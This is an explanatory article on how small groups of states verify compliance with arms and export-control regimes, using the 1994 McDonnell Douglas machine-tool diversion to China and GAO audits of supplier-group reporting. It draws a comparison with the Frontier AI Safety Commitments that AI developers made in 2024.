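# How small groups of states check compliance with arms and export controls, and what carries over to AI developers

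## What small-group regimes are and what has to be checked

A small-group regime is an arrangement among a limited number of states that accept common limits on their weapons or common rules for exporting sensitive technology. Some are treaties, and others are informal understandings without legal force that each member carries out through its own laws. Western governments set up the earliest in the 1950s, and four groups of supplier states still coordinate controls on nuclear, chemical, biological, missile and conventional-arms technology. Members check one another, their exporters and their exporters' customers through reports, inspections and information exchanges. These methods have drawn new interest because competing developers of advanced AI have also adopted common safety rules, but no joint inspectorate checks whether they comply.

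### One machine tool, three questions

A five-axis machine tool cuts metal in five directions at once and makes light, strong parts for aircraft. In 1994 the American company McDonnell Douglas sold machines from a plant it was closing in Columbus, Ohio, which had made parts for the B-1 bomber and the Peacekeeper missile. The buyer was CATIC, a Chinese state company that buys for both military and civil aviation. The machines were supposed to make parts for airliners that the two companies were building together in China. By March 1995 one of the five-axis machines was at the Nanchang Aircraft Company, which made fighter aircraft and cruise missiles and had no role in the airliner programme. *Export Controls* (1996), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reconstructed the sale.

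It raises three questions that people often treat as one. Did the United States keep its promise to other governments? Did McDonnell Douglas obey the US government? Did CATIC use the machine as it had declared?

The American promise went back to CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which Western allies withheld technology from communist states. A CoCom member that wanted to sell a five-axis machine to China had to notify the other members and get the consent of every one. When the members disbanded the committee in March 1994, they agreed to keep controlling such machines but dropped the duty to notify. Six months later the Commerce Department licensed the sale, with no obligation to tell the former partners beforehand. Judging by the facts GAO collected, the United States kept its promise. It required a licence, and officials from five agencies debated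 the case for about three months and attached 14 conditions. The promise was only to control these exports, and a government that examines a sale before approving it has done so, even if the sale turns out badly.

McDonnell Douglas's licences required it to the US government to keep the machines in one place until CATIC built a planned factory, and to inspect and report on them. The company's own inventory revealed the diversion on March 24, 1995, when it found six machines at Nanchang and the rest at two sites in the port of Tianjin. The company reported this in writing eleven days later, and officials told GAO that the prompt discovery showed the licence conditions were working. But in August 1994 the company had assured the Defense Department that it had a firm contract to build 40 airliners in China, even though it had agreed in principle in May to amend that contract. Defence officials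 had learned from the press that the number might be cut to 20. *Commerce Department Imposes $2.12 Million Civil Penalty on McDonnell Douglas* (2001) announced a settlement of charges that the company had misled licensing officers about the end use and the end user, and had breached its licence conditions.

CATIC's conduct is clearest in the case of another of the six machines, a hydraulic press that shapes sheet metal. In April 1994 TAL Industries, a CATIC subsidiary, certified that the press would be stored in a Beijing warehouse, but it went to a new building in Nanchang designed to hold it. TAL later pleaded no contest to a charge of false certification and received a $1 million criminal fine, according to the US Department of Commerce's *People's Republic of China Corporate Entity Waives Sovereign Immunity* (2001). No one had yet put the machines to military use. GAO found that CATIC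 had only partly installed the press and had not uncrated the others. All the machines reached an approved factory in Shanghai about 17 months after the first report of the diversion. Staff there told GAO that they already had two such presses and no plans for a third.

Every member of a regime can therefore keep its promise while a controlled machine ends up in a cruise-missile factory. Conversely, a buyer may use a machine exactly as declared even though the exporting state had promised its partners not to allow the sale.

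### The working vocabulary

The Ohio machines were dual-use items, meaning goods, programs or techniques with both civilian and military uses. The US legal definition is somewhat broader and also includes uses in terrorism and law enforcement, as Casey (2023) notes in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a study for Congress. A five-axis machine can also cut dies for car body panels or make medical equipment, so inspectors can rarely tell its purpose from the hardware alone.

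A control list is the agreed list of items that may not leave a member's territory without a government licence. *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2019) explains that such lists rest on technical parameters and thresholds, chosen to catch the transfers that matter with little harm to ordinary trade. The Missile Technology Control Regime, for example, puts its strictest limits on rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. An engineer can test a rocket against those two thresholds, and two governments that test the same rocket should get the same answer.

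Monitoring is collecting information about what a party does, and verification is using that information to judge whether the party keeps a stated rule. McDonnell Douglas's inventory was monitoring. Commerce verified compliance when it compared the result with the licences and told the company that the move to Nanchang was a "direct violation" of their conditions. The judgement was easy because the rule concerned a location. The ban on military use would have been much harder to verify. The licences required meters on the machines, but during the review officials pointed out that a meter records how long a machine has run, not what it made. Company staff on the site could have recognised a part that did not belong to the airliner, but they could not have told whether it was for a weapon or another commercial product.

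Like-minded states broadly agree on the danger and on whom to guard against, but they may still compete commercially, as CoCom's members did. Industry officials told GAO that Japanese and German firms were marketing advanced machine tools in China. When allies compete for sales, a state that refuses one has a practical reason to want to know what the others are approving.

### Reports, inspections and shared information

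Governments have three main ways of learning what a party does, and each suits some of the three questions better than others.

A report is a party's own account of its conduct. Members of the supplier groups report licensing decisions to one another. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods, exchange notifications of arms transfers twice a year and also report transfers or refusals of certain dual-use items. These reports help answer the member's question because partners can use them to compare one government's decisions with another's. Exporters' reports to their own governments help answer the exporter's question in the same way. Readers can't detect omissions in either kind of report unless they have other information to compare it with.

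Visiting a site is the best way to find out where a machine is and whether anyone has installed it. Inspection is therefore most useful for checking buyers, provided that the buyer's government lets the inspectors in. China objected to American checks after shipment, and embassy staff never visited Nanchang. Inspection can also show whether a member is keeping a promise about physical things on its own soil, such as weapons or nuclear material. It is much less useful for promises about licensing, because the evidence is in a ministry's files and the supplier groups have given no one the right to read them. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has no regime-wide provisions for compliance or verification, and partners with doubts about one another discuss them bilaterally.

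Shared information comes from someone other than the party under scrutiny. It includes other governments' refusals and intelligence on front companies. States use it mainly to judge a buyer before the goods leave, but it can also test an exporter's claims. While Washington was considering the Ohio machines, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had no commercial interest in the sale, reported that they exceeded what 40 airliners required, which was evidence against the stated end use. Shared refusals also help with the member's question, since they show when one member has approved what another turned down. But states choose what to pass on. Brockmann found that members often withhold information they consider too sensitive for some other members and give it to close partners through other channels.

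One supplier group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, relies on outside inspectors for part of the checking. It makes International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, meaning the agency's accounting checks and inspections, a condition of supply, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The agency therefore checks whether buyers comply, while the group remains responsible for checking its own members.

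### The main regimes and how they grew

| Regime | Founded | Members at the start | Members now | Subject | Legal status | Main means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1950 | Western states led by the United States | Dissolved 1994, with 17 members | Exports to communist states | Informal | Advance notice and unanimous consent |
| Western European Union's arms agency | 1955 | 7 | Union closed 2011, with 10 full members | Limits on members' armaments, especially West Germany's | Treaty | Members' returns and agency inspections |
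| Euratom | 1958 | 6 | 27 | Civil nuclear material | Treaty | Accounting reports and inspections by the European Commission |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974–75 | 7 | 48 | Nuclear and related dual-use exports | Informal | Shared refusals; international safeguards on buyers |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 15, and the European Commission | 42, and the European Union | Exports usable for chemical and biological weapons | Informal | Shared refusals and other information |
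| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 7 | 35 | Missiles, drones and their technology | Informal | Shared refusals; bilateral consultation |
| ABACC (Argentina and Brazil) | 1991 | 2 | 2 | All nuclear material in both countries | Treaty | Accounting reports; inspectors from each country visit the other |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 33 | 42 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | Informal | Reports of transfers and refusals |

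The three bodies in the table with treaties and inspectors cover promises about weapons or nuclear material inside their members' own territory. The five informal groups cover promises about exports. Their rules bind companies only when each member writes them into national law, and each government decides for itself what to license. CoCom was an exception, because the allies could veto listed sales.

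"Small" no longer fits several of the groups very well. The missile regime began with the seven leading industrial democracies and now has 35 members. The Australia Group has grown from the 15 countries and the European Commission that met in Brussels in June 1985 to 42 countries and the European Union, by its own account (Australia Group, 2025). The Wassenaar Arrangement was large from the start and has grown from 33 members to 42, according to its head of secretariat in *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026).

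These groups also had rivals as members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants* dates seven states' membership from 1974, including that of Russia, then the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was thus helping Western governments restrict nuclear exports while the same governments were restricting exports to it through CoCom. The two sides agreed on little besides the danger of nuclear proliferation, but that was enough for a group that dealt only with nuclear exports. Russia joined the missile regime in 1995, and China joined the nuclear group in 2004. China also applied to the other three supplier groups, but members' concerns about its proliferation record stalled the applications, according to a June 2026 account by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

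The groups had good reasons to expand, because a control does little if the buyer can turn to a supplier outside the group or route the goods through a country that does not check them. But all four surviving supplier groups decide by consensus, so each new member is another state that can block a change to the control list. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* records that a Russian veto stopped several additions to the Wassenaar lists in 2025, and that a growing number of states and the European Union then adopted their own controls on the blocked items. Discussions inside the group had still given them common proposals to adopt.

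Casey reports that such difficulties have led some American policymakers and experts to favour smaller groups of like-minded states, closer to the CoCom pattern. Brockmann warns against expecting too much from smaller groups. Even the fairly like-minded members of the Australia Group often struggle to agree on new members and on entirely new list items, because technical parameters affect national industries. A smaller group would remove a hostile state's veto, but its members' industries would still compete with each other.

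### A norm among AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A norm among such companies is a rule that each publicly accepts and expects its rivals to follow, though no law requires it. The best-known example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including American, Chinese and Emirati ones, agreed to at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Four more, including the chipmaker Nvidia, joined in February 2025, MLex (2025) reported. Each company agreed to publish its own safety framework, setting out which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. If it cannot keep the risk below the threshold, it is not to develop or deploy the model at all. The text, reproduced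 in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), calls for public transparency on these points, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. Companies should share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments, and explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in judging whether they follow their frameworks. The commitments resemble the promise a member makes in a supplier group, except that supplier-group members work from a common control list, while each AI company sets its own thresholds. Two companies can therefore both keep the Seoul promise while holding their models to different limits.

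## The written procedures of the supplier groups

Members of a supplier group check one another mainly through the information they have promised to share about their export decisions. The groups differ most in when members must share it. CoCom's members had to ask the others before selling. In three of today's four groups, a member has to consult a partner before approving a sale that the partner has refused. Members of the fourth, Wassenaar, may approve such a sale first and report it afterwards.

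### CoCom's review before a sale

CoCom had no treaty, and in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) the US Office of Technology Assessment doubted that CoCom's members had ever put their agreement in writing. According to Raanan's *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (1991), they recorded their working procedures in footnotes to the control lists. The lists were secret, but outsiders could infer most of the industrial list from the published US list, which marked the items that only the United States controlled. Members kept CoCom informal for political reasons. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because other members, notably France, would not acknowledge it in public.

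The committee kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods. Members seldom argued over munitions or nuclear items, so most of the work concerned the industrial list, which covered dual-use items and had three parts:

- International List I held the embargoed items, which members agreed not to sell to communist states unless the committee granted an exception.
- International List II held items that members could sell up to a stated number or value. Anything above that needed an exception.
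- International List III held items that members could sell, provided the exporting government watched how the buyer used them and reported to the committee.

A firm that wanted to sell an item from List I applied to its own government. If the government favoured the sale, it sent the request to Paris, where representatives of all the members met weekly to consider exceptions. Every government reviewed the request and recommended full approval, partial approval or refusal. In Washington, officials from the departments of State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury reviewed it together, with advice from the CIA, and passed disagreements up to more senior officials. They considered the technical specifications, the proposed use and user, and whether the buyer could get the item outside CoCom. The committee had 18 days to decide and could approve a sale only if every member agreed. If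 it missed that deadline, the case was automatically postponed by two weeks, and the requesting government could then allow further delays of a week at a time.

A refusal by the committee had no legal force. A government could go ahead by declaring that the sale was in its national interest. A State Department official counted only about 12 such declarations in 30 years, but governments could also avoid the committee quietly by not submitting difficult cases. Britain, for example, took its proposal to sell Harrier jets to China directly to other governments at the highest political level. The committee also could not punish anyone. Members prosecuted their own firms under national law, and the US Congress imposed its own sanctions on Japan's Toshiba Machine, which had sold the Soviet Union machines for milling propellers.

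The Office of Technology Assessment collected the number of exceptions that the committee approved:

| Year | Exceptions approved | Of these, requested by the United States | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 884 | 432 | 49% |
| 1977 | 836 | 358 | 43% |
| 1978 | 1,035 | 500 | 48% |

(The study also prints a figure of 886 for 1977, but only 836 fits that year's total of 1,087 cases.)

The committee approved about 96 per cent of the cases it decided in 1976 and 1977. Governments held back requests that they expected to fail, so the high approval rate does not prove that the review was lax. In 1977 the committee turned down 31 requests, and the United States objected to 30 of them. The United States, one of 15 members, also made the most requests for exceptions, and the committee turned down none of them from 1974 to 1977. The office thought that the American lead in computers might explain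 the number of American requests, because computers were among the most common items on the embargo list and American firms were often the preferred or only suppliers.

Prior review also gave competitors a chance to delay one another. The United States regularly missed the 18-day limit. GAO examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that some American officials did not know the limit existed. Some foreign governments and businesses suspected Washington of holding up their sales to help American companies, while others blamed its cumbersome procedures. French officials complained that a country without a product would block a rival's sale until it had developed the product itself. GAO called its interviews impressionistic, and they are stronger evidence of distrust among members than of vetoes cast for commercial gain. French and German officials believed that rivalry was also useful, because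 companies watched their foreign competitors and noticed when one evaded the rules.

### Import certificates and delivery verification

CoCom reviewed sales to communist states, but a buyer there could try to avoid review by having a firm in a member country order the goods and ship them on. Members guarded against this with two documents, the import certificate and the delivery verification, which Raanan describes as a single system.

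The import certificate came first. The importing firm stated that it intended to receive the goods and would not re-export them without its own government's approval. That government certified the statement, and the firm gave it to the exporter. The procedure put the importer's promise on record. The importing government also learned from it that controlled goods were coming into its territory, so it could watch for attempts to send them elsewhere.

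Delivery verification confirmed after shipment that the goods had arrived. Britain's export regulations of 1989 similarly required exporters to prove on demand that their goods had reached the licensed destination. Breaches of the regulations carried a fine of up to £2,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

These papers helped governments check exporters and buyers, but they gave CoCom no way to check its own members. Each government vouched for the firms on its territory, and nobody reviewed how carefully it did so. Proof of arrival also did not show what had happened to a machine a year later. Finding that out usually takes a visit to the buyer.

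### What Wassenaar's members report

CoCom's members gave up the veto when they replaced CoCom with the Wassenaar Arrangement. Under the arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), members only have to report their decisions to one another, and how much they report depends on the item. The arrangement's general list of dual-use goods contains a Sensitive List, which in turn contains a Very Sensitive List.

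| Event | When members report it | What the notice contains |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of major conventional arms | Every six months | Quantity and receiving state; model and type, except for missiles |
| Refusal of an item on the general dual-use list | Twice a year, as totals | Item, country of destination, number of licences and units, reason |
| Refusal of a sensitive or very sensitive item | One by one, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60 | Item and quantity; names and addresses of the consignee, agents and end user; stated use; reason |
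| Licence or transfer of a sensitive or very sensitive item | Twice a year, as totals | Item, quantity, country of destination |
| Approval of a sensitive or very sensitive item after another member refused an essentially identical sale in the past three years | Preferably within 30 days and at most within 60 | Not specified |

A notice that a member has refused to sell a sensitive item names the buyer, but the half-yearly totals of approved sales give only the country. Suppose one member refuses to sell a machine to a particular factory and later reads that another member has licensed three such machines for the same country. The first member cannot tell from the totals whether the factory got one. The last notice in the table provides that information, because a government that approves a sale another member refused must tell all the members.

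The notice comes after the decision, however, and under the founding text one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. Members report only exports to states outside the arrangement. They report refusals only when the reasons relate to the arrangement's purposes, which leaves the refusing government some discretion. Members need not give special notice of a sale made more than three years after the refusal, or of any sale of an item that appears only on the general list.

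Members also share more general information, such as the companies, routes and foreign experts that a country uses to acquire technology. The text lists possible subjects for this information, and each government decides what to contribute.

### Consulting before undercutting a partner

The other three groups use a no-undercut rule, under which a government contacts the one that refused an export before deciding whether to license a similar one. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) contain the clearest version. If one member has refused an export, another will license an essentially identical one only after consulting the first, unless the refusal has expired or the first member has withdrawn it. For dual-use equipment, "essentially identical" means equipment with the same or similar specifications and performance, sold to the same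 consignee.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its rule in Warsaw in 1992. The group's own account, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group: Its Guidelines, Origins, Structure, and Role* (2022), describes procedures for members to notify each other when they refuse a dual-use export, and for ensuring that no member approves such a transfer without first consulting the government that gave notice of the refusal. The Missile Technology Control Regime has a similar policy, according to Brockmann.

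These rules require the second government to consult the first, but it can still approve the sale after hearing the objections. Brockmann describes a somewhat stronger commitment that would lead members to refuse as well in most cases. That may be how members understand it, but the Australia Group's wording leaves the final decision with the government considering the licence, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group states that it takes no collective decisions on licence applications. Consultation still makes it harder to undercut a partner by accident. It also allows the first government to explain its refusal in confidence, perhaps with intelligence about the buyer that it would not put in a notice to more than 40 states.

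The Australia Group's guidelines are written as a declaration by a single government, with a blank for its name. A state outside the group can adopt the main text, but the no-undercut rule is in a separate part for members only, so a non-member can apply the same controls without taking part in the consultations. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also invites outside states to declare that they will follow its guidelines, and says that neither the group nor its members play an active role in verifying these declarations.

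Members do not always work from the same lists. The Nuclear Suppliers Group publishes agreed changes to its lists every year and sends them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for official publication every three years, according to the group's slides (2026). Each government chooses which of the two publications to act on, so one member may require a licence for a newly listed item before another does, with both following the rules.

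### Outside inspectors as a condition of supply

Notices and consultations do not cover what happens to goods after a sale. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group therefore supply the most sensitive items only to countries that have accepted IAEA inspectors.

The Zangger Committee, a group of 15 nuclear suppliers, first met in 1971 to work out what the Non-Proliferation Treaty required of exporters. By 1974 its members had agreed on a "trigger list" of equipment designed or prepared especially for nuclear use. They would export a listed item to a country outside the treaty only if IAEA safeguards covered the nuclear material that the item would produce, process or use. They also agreed to circulate confidential reports every April on their exports to such countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group built its guidelines on this work after India's 1974 nuclear test, which showed that a state could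 misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes.

At first the group's members required safeguards only at facilities that used the supplied items, so a buyer could accept inspectors at one plant and keep them out of another. In 1992 the members made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002) explains that the buyer's country must have an agreement with the IAEA covering all its nuclear facilities, not only those that receive a particular item. The condition applies to every country that the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state.

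An exporting government checks that the buyer's country has a full-scope agreement and obtains formal assurances from the buyer's government. For the most sensitive items, these include a promise not to pass the items to a third country without the supplier's consent. Since 1994 the exporting government must also be satisfied that the sale would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, even if the buyer's country has signed every relevant treaty. IAEA inspectors then check the nuclear material, so the exporting government needs no inspectors of its own. Its partners can easily see whether it has observed the main condition, because it is public knowledge which countries have full-scope agreements.

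Members added further conditions for technology used to enrich uranium or to separate plutonium from spent fuel. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies* (2011) quotes a rule that the buyer's country must also have an Additional Protocol in force, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access. VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025) notes that states with such a protocol report their exports of listed nuclear equipment. Inspectors can then compare a supplier's reported exports with what the buyer has declared.

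Dual-use items do not trigger safeguards, and Iraq exploited this gap before 1991. Although it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it bought dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover and used them to make equipment on the trigger list. The group responded in 1992 with dual-use guidelines, under which governments themselves judge the buyer.

The other gap is that members can waive the condition by consensus. In 2008 they agreed to allow exports to India's civil nuclear facilities, although India did not have full-scope safeguards. They cited India's separation of its civil facilities from the rest of its programme and its safeguards agreement for the civil part, under which inspectors would check the facilities that received the goods. Members also undertook to tell each other about the transfers they approved.

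### Catch-all controls

A control list has thresholds, and a buyer can order a machine that falls just below one. Catch-all controls let a government require a licence for an unlisted item if it could contribute to a weapons programme. GAO reports that in June 2002 the Australia Group became the first of the four groups to require its members to have such controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group followed in 2004. Wassenaar's members adopted a statement of understanding on unlisted dual-use items in December 2003.

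Under the Australia Group's guidelines, an exporter needs a licence if its government has told it that an item may be intended for chemical or biological weapons. An exporter who knows of such a purpose must tell the government, which decides whether to require a licence. An ordinary pump could therefore need a licence for one customer and not for another.

Catch-all controls close a gap in the lists but make members harder to compare. Two governments may reach different decisions about the same unlisted pump because only one has intelligence about the customer, and neither has broken the rule. The no-undercut rule gives little help because the Australia Group excludes refusals under catch-all controls from it, and the guidelines only encourage members to exchange information about those refusals. A second government that has not heard about a refusal may not require a licence at all. Its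 exporter then has no reason to apply, and the government has no decision to consult anyone about.

### One refused sale under three sets of rules

Suppose that on 1 March Canada refuses a licence for a machine tool ordered by a foreign factory, and the factory then approaches a Japanese firm for an equivalent machine. Canada and Japan were both in CoCom and are in the later groups. Assume the machine is on the relevant control list in each case.

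Under CoCom, if the factory had been in a communist country, the committee would not have considered Canada's refusal, because it reviewed only sales that a government wanted to allow. If Japan wanted to allow its sale, it would have had to send the request to Paris. Canada and every other member would then have learned of the order before the machine left Japan, and any of them could have objected. Japan could have avoided this only by withholding the case from the committee or by invoking its national interest.

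If the machine is on Wassenaar's sensitive list, Canada sends all the other members a notice of its refusal that names the factory, preferably by 31 March and at the latest by 30 April. Japan may still approve its own firm's sale without consulting Canada. If it does so on 1 June, it has until 31 July to tell the other members, and the machine may already be at the factory by then. If the machine is only on the general list, Canada's refusal is reported to the other members in a half-yearly total that does not name the factory, and Japan does not have to announce its approval.

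In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which also controls dual-use machine tools, Canada notifies the other members of its refusal. Japan must then consult Canada before it approves the order. Canada learns of the proposed sale in time to argue against it, but cannot block the sale as it could have in CoCom.

That protection depends on a prompt notice from Canada. GAO found in 2002 that Wassenaar was the only one of the four groups with deadlines for reporting. If Canada's notice arrives after Japan has licensed the machine, Japan has undercut Canada without knowing there was anything to discuss. A buyer may also be able to avoid a consultation by changing the name on the order. The Australia Group's definition of an essentially identical export excludes equipment sold to a different consignee, even if both consignees intend to pass it to the same factory.

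The texts set out what the two governments have promised to do, but they do not show whether Canada sent its notice or Japan made the call. Outsiders cannot see the notices, because Wassenaar's members treat the information they exchange as privileged diplomatic communications. To find out whether a government has complied, someone has to compare the notices it sent with the licensing decisions in its files.

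## Audits of what members reported

GAO audited the reporting of all four supplier groups in 2001 and 2002. It had access to licensing data only for the United States, so it could check only US notices against it. For the other members, it had to rely on the notices alone.

The auditors reviewed the lists of refusals circulated in all four groups and the approvals that Wassenaar's members report. They also interviewed officials of eight governments and received written answers from several, including Russia's. Every request for documents went through the State Department, and most of its offices took months to respond. The department also declined to show the auditors its overdue draft reports to Congress on how well other countries were complying with arms control agreements, including the missile regime. The audit is therefore good evidence of how notices moved between governments, but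 much weaker evidence of whether those governments kept their promises.

### Refusals that went unreported

American files show that from 1996 the United States refused 27 licences for items on the Australia Group's list, to buyers in countries such as China, India and Syria, and did not tell the group about any of them. Fifteen of the cases involved chemicals that a buyer could turn into toxic agents. The State Department said that it did not have to report these refusals because it had made them for reasons other than chemical and biological weapons. The group's secretariat disagreed, saying that members should report every refusal of a listed item so that partners do not undercut it. The department's own papers also showed that officials had reviewed 13 of the applications for chemical and biological weapons concerns, and the department could not explain why it had not reported those refusals.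 Another five applications involved buyers already named in earlier notices.

The United States was otherwise one of the more active reporters. GAO counted 951 refusal notices across all four groups, and three countries had sent 66 per cent of them. Depending on the group, between 45 and 65 per cent of members had never sent one. American and foreign officials could not say why. An analysis of one group's notices in 2000 had recommended finding out, but GAO saw no sign that anyone had tried.

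A member that has never sent a notice may have had no applications to refuse, may have approved them all, or may have refused some without reporting it. The first explanation may apply to some members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. *Strengthening Multilateral Export Controls* (Beck, Craft and colleagues, 2002), a University of Georgia study, counted only 23 countries with relevant nuclear capabilities or industries among the group's 40 members.

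Officials told the auditors that Australia, France and Japan discouraged firms from applying for licences they would probably not get. Suppose a Japanese firm asks its ministry about an order from a suspect factory, hears that an application would fail, and drops the order. Japan has stopped the sale but has no refusal to report. If the factory then approaches a Canadian firm, Canadian officials will find no warning in the group's records. To distinguish discouraged applications from unreported refusals, an auditor would need to know how many applications each member received, how many it refused, and how many refusals it reported. The groups' records contained only the number of reported refusals.

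### Late notices

The auditors could measure delays only in Wassenaar, and even there the result was disputed.

| Group | How refusals reached the members in 2002 | What GAO could learn about members' delays |
|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | Weekly, on paper | Nothing, because members dated their refusals in different ways |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Monthly, on paper | Nothing precise, because the US records gave only the month of refusal |
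| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Electronically, in two days on average | Nothing, because the date could be that of the refusal or of the notice |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Electronically; average time unknown | Members met the schedule about 36 per cent of the time from 1997 to 2001 |

Wassenaar's secretariat objected to any analysis of its notices before it had finished entering them in a database, which it expected to do in early 2003. It said that earlier results would be flawed and open to revision, so the 36 per cent figure is provisional. The figure also covers the years before most members began using Wassenaar's electronic system in January 2002.

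Even a notice sent on time may come too late. The chair of one group told GAO that even a month's delay would give a country of concern more than enough time to find another supplier, and Wassenaar's limit is 60 days. The American delay arose partly because the government did not report a refusal until the exporter had appealed or given up the right to appeal. In August 2002 Commerce Department officials recommended sending the notice as soon as the exporter learned that the government intended to refuse.

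Old notices were also hard to find. State Department staff retrieved records from the two electronic systems in minutes but took six months to produce the same kind of information for the Australia Group and the missile regime, because they had to search drawers of paper files. A licensing officer checking whether a partner had already turned down a buyer would have had the same difficulty.

### Approvals that partners could not see

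None of the three groups with a no-undercut rule collected information on approvals, so nobody could readily check whether members followed the rule. Suppose Canada reports to the Nuclear Suppliers Group that it has refused to sell a machine tool to a factory, and hears nothing back from Japan. Japan may have had no application from the factory, or it may have licensed an equivalent machine without contacting Canada. The group's records would look the same either way, and Canada would learn of the sale only through intelligence or by chance. American officials said that Wassenaar's half-yearly totals were not detailed enough to reveal an undercut sale either.

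In May 2002 the United States proposed that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group start reporting the exports they approved. Members discussed the idea that September, but some worried about revealing commercial secrets. One State Department official told GAO that such reports were unnecessary because members policed themselves and the no-undercut rule rested on trust. In its formal reply to the audit, dated 16 October, the department also doubted that telling partners about approved American exports would be of much use. Five days earlier, one of its senior officials had called for members to share more about approvals so that they could monitor compliance with the rule.

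The department also said that the audit had found no shortcomings "of nonproliferation significance". It considered information about front companies, buyers and procurement trends the most valuable that members exchanged, and it said that weapons programmes got most of their listed goods from countries outside the groups. The auditors agreed that outside suppliers were a serious problem. But the department had mostly just listed what members had promised, which does not show that they were doing it.

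### Adopting the lists and admitting new members

Members' controls can also differ because members adopt agreed changes to the control lists at different speeds. The European Union put Wassenaar's changes of December 2000 into law within 3 months, while the United States took 15 months to adopt them all. Commerce officials said that American regulations took longer because they also included explanations of each change for exporters, whereas some other members copied the agreed text word for word. Only the Australia Group tried to find out whether its members had adopted its latest changes, and no group recorded when members did so. The State Department knew of no case of a buyer exploiting such a delay, but GAO replied that the department could not rule it out without those dates.

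Two members can also apply the same entry differently. Wassenaar and the United States both required licences for computers above 28,000 million theoretical operations per second, but an American exception let firms sell much faster machines without one. In January 2002 President Bush announced that the exception's limit for countries such as China, India and Russia would rise from 85,000 million to 190,000 million. Several members accused the United States of acting alone, and that September the group raised its own threshold to 190,000 million.

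Long delays are still common, and the European Union is no longer quick. The European Commission adopted the groups' 2023 decisions in September 2024, according to its *2024 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2024), at least eight months after the groups made them. The 2025 decisions did not appear in the EU's Official Journal until 19 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master*. That wait included two months for the Council and the European Parliament to examine the new list. Britain's changes were due to take effect in early December 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026).

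All four groups consider whether an applicant has an effective system of export controls, but individual members make their own assessments, and no group's chair or secretariat inspects the system. According to American officials and documents, three countries joined without meeting the standard. Argentina joined Wassenaar in 1996 but had no controls on dual-use goods in force until June 2000. Belarus had controls when it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group but did not enforce them adequately. Russia belonged to three groups, and American officials said in 2002 that its system was still not effective. Such cases suggest another reason why some members may have reported no licence refusals, which is that they did not require licences for the goods in question.

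Beck and colleagues point out that members do not look closely at exports to one another because they assume their partners have adequate controls. A buyer in a member state with weak controls may therefore obtain sensitive goods and ship them on more easily than a buyer outside the groups. Governments sometimes accepted that risk for political reasons. The United States, for example, pushed for Ukraine's admission to the missile regime. Some officials also believed that Russia would have exported more sensitive technology if it had been left outside, which is plausible but impossible to test.

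### What officials thought of the groups

The Georgia researchers interviewed officials from 24 countries and sent a written survey to current and former export control officials, but so few replied that the researchers used the survey mainly to supplement the interviews. Most respondents rated the groups' performance as "average", and 80 per cent said that multilateral controls had become more effective over the previous ten years, though they were judging a system they had helped to run. None of the government officials interviewed wanted to abolish the groups, but many complained about vague rules and members that blocked decisions. One said that because the commitments were informal, nobody could speak of a violation, only of exports "inconsistent" with the guidelines.

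Exporters' own reports to their governments seem to have been more revealing. In 2001 the same university centre surveyed 120 leading American exporters of munitions and dual-use items. Nearly 54 per cent had reported violations of their own, and almost 27 per cent had received a warning letter from the government. A government authority can inspect a company's files and prosecute it, but no body has such power over the members of a supplier group.

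In late 2021 the University of Georgia surveyed export control professionals again. Respondents shared the groups' goals, but many worried about a lack of training, especially on emerging technologies (University of Georgia, 2023).

### What became of the recommendations

GAO recommended that the State Department work with other members on a strategy for fuller reporting and for minimum standards for national export controls, report every American refusal of a listed item as soon as the exporter learned of the refusal, and set criteria for judging whether the groups were effective. The department promised to consider the recommendations in a review that the president had ordered. When Boese followed this up for *GAO Says Multilateral Export Control Regimes Too Weak*, several State Department and White House officials had not heard of the review.

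The National Security Council never finished the study. GAO's record lists all three recommendations as "Closed – Not Implemented". The United States would have needed other governments to agree to change the groups' procedures, but it could have reported its own refusals on its own.

A later GAO audit, on drones in 2012, did not repeat the comparison of notices with licensing files, but it found another obstacle to reporting approvals. The State Department's licensing database could not produce totals for the military drone exports that the department had authorised. A government with that problem would struggle to give its partners a full account of what it had approved.

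### Vetoes and national lists

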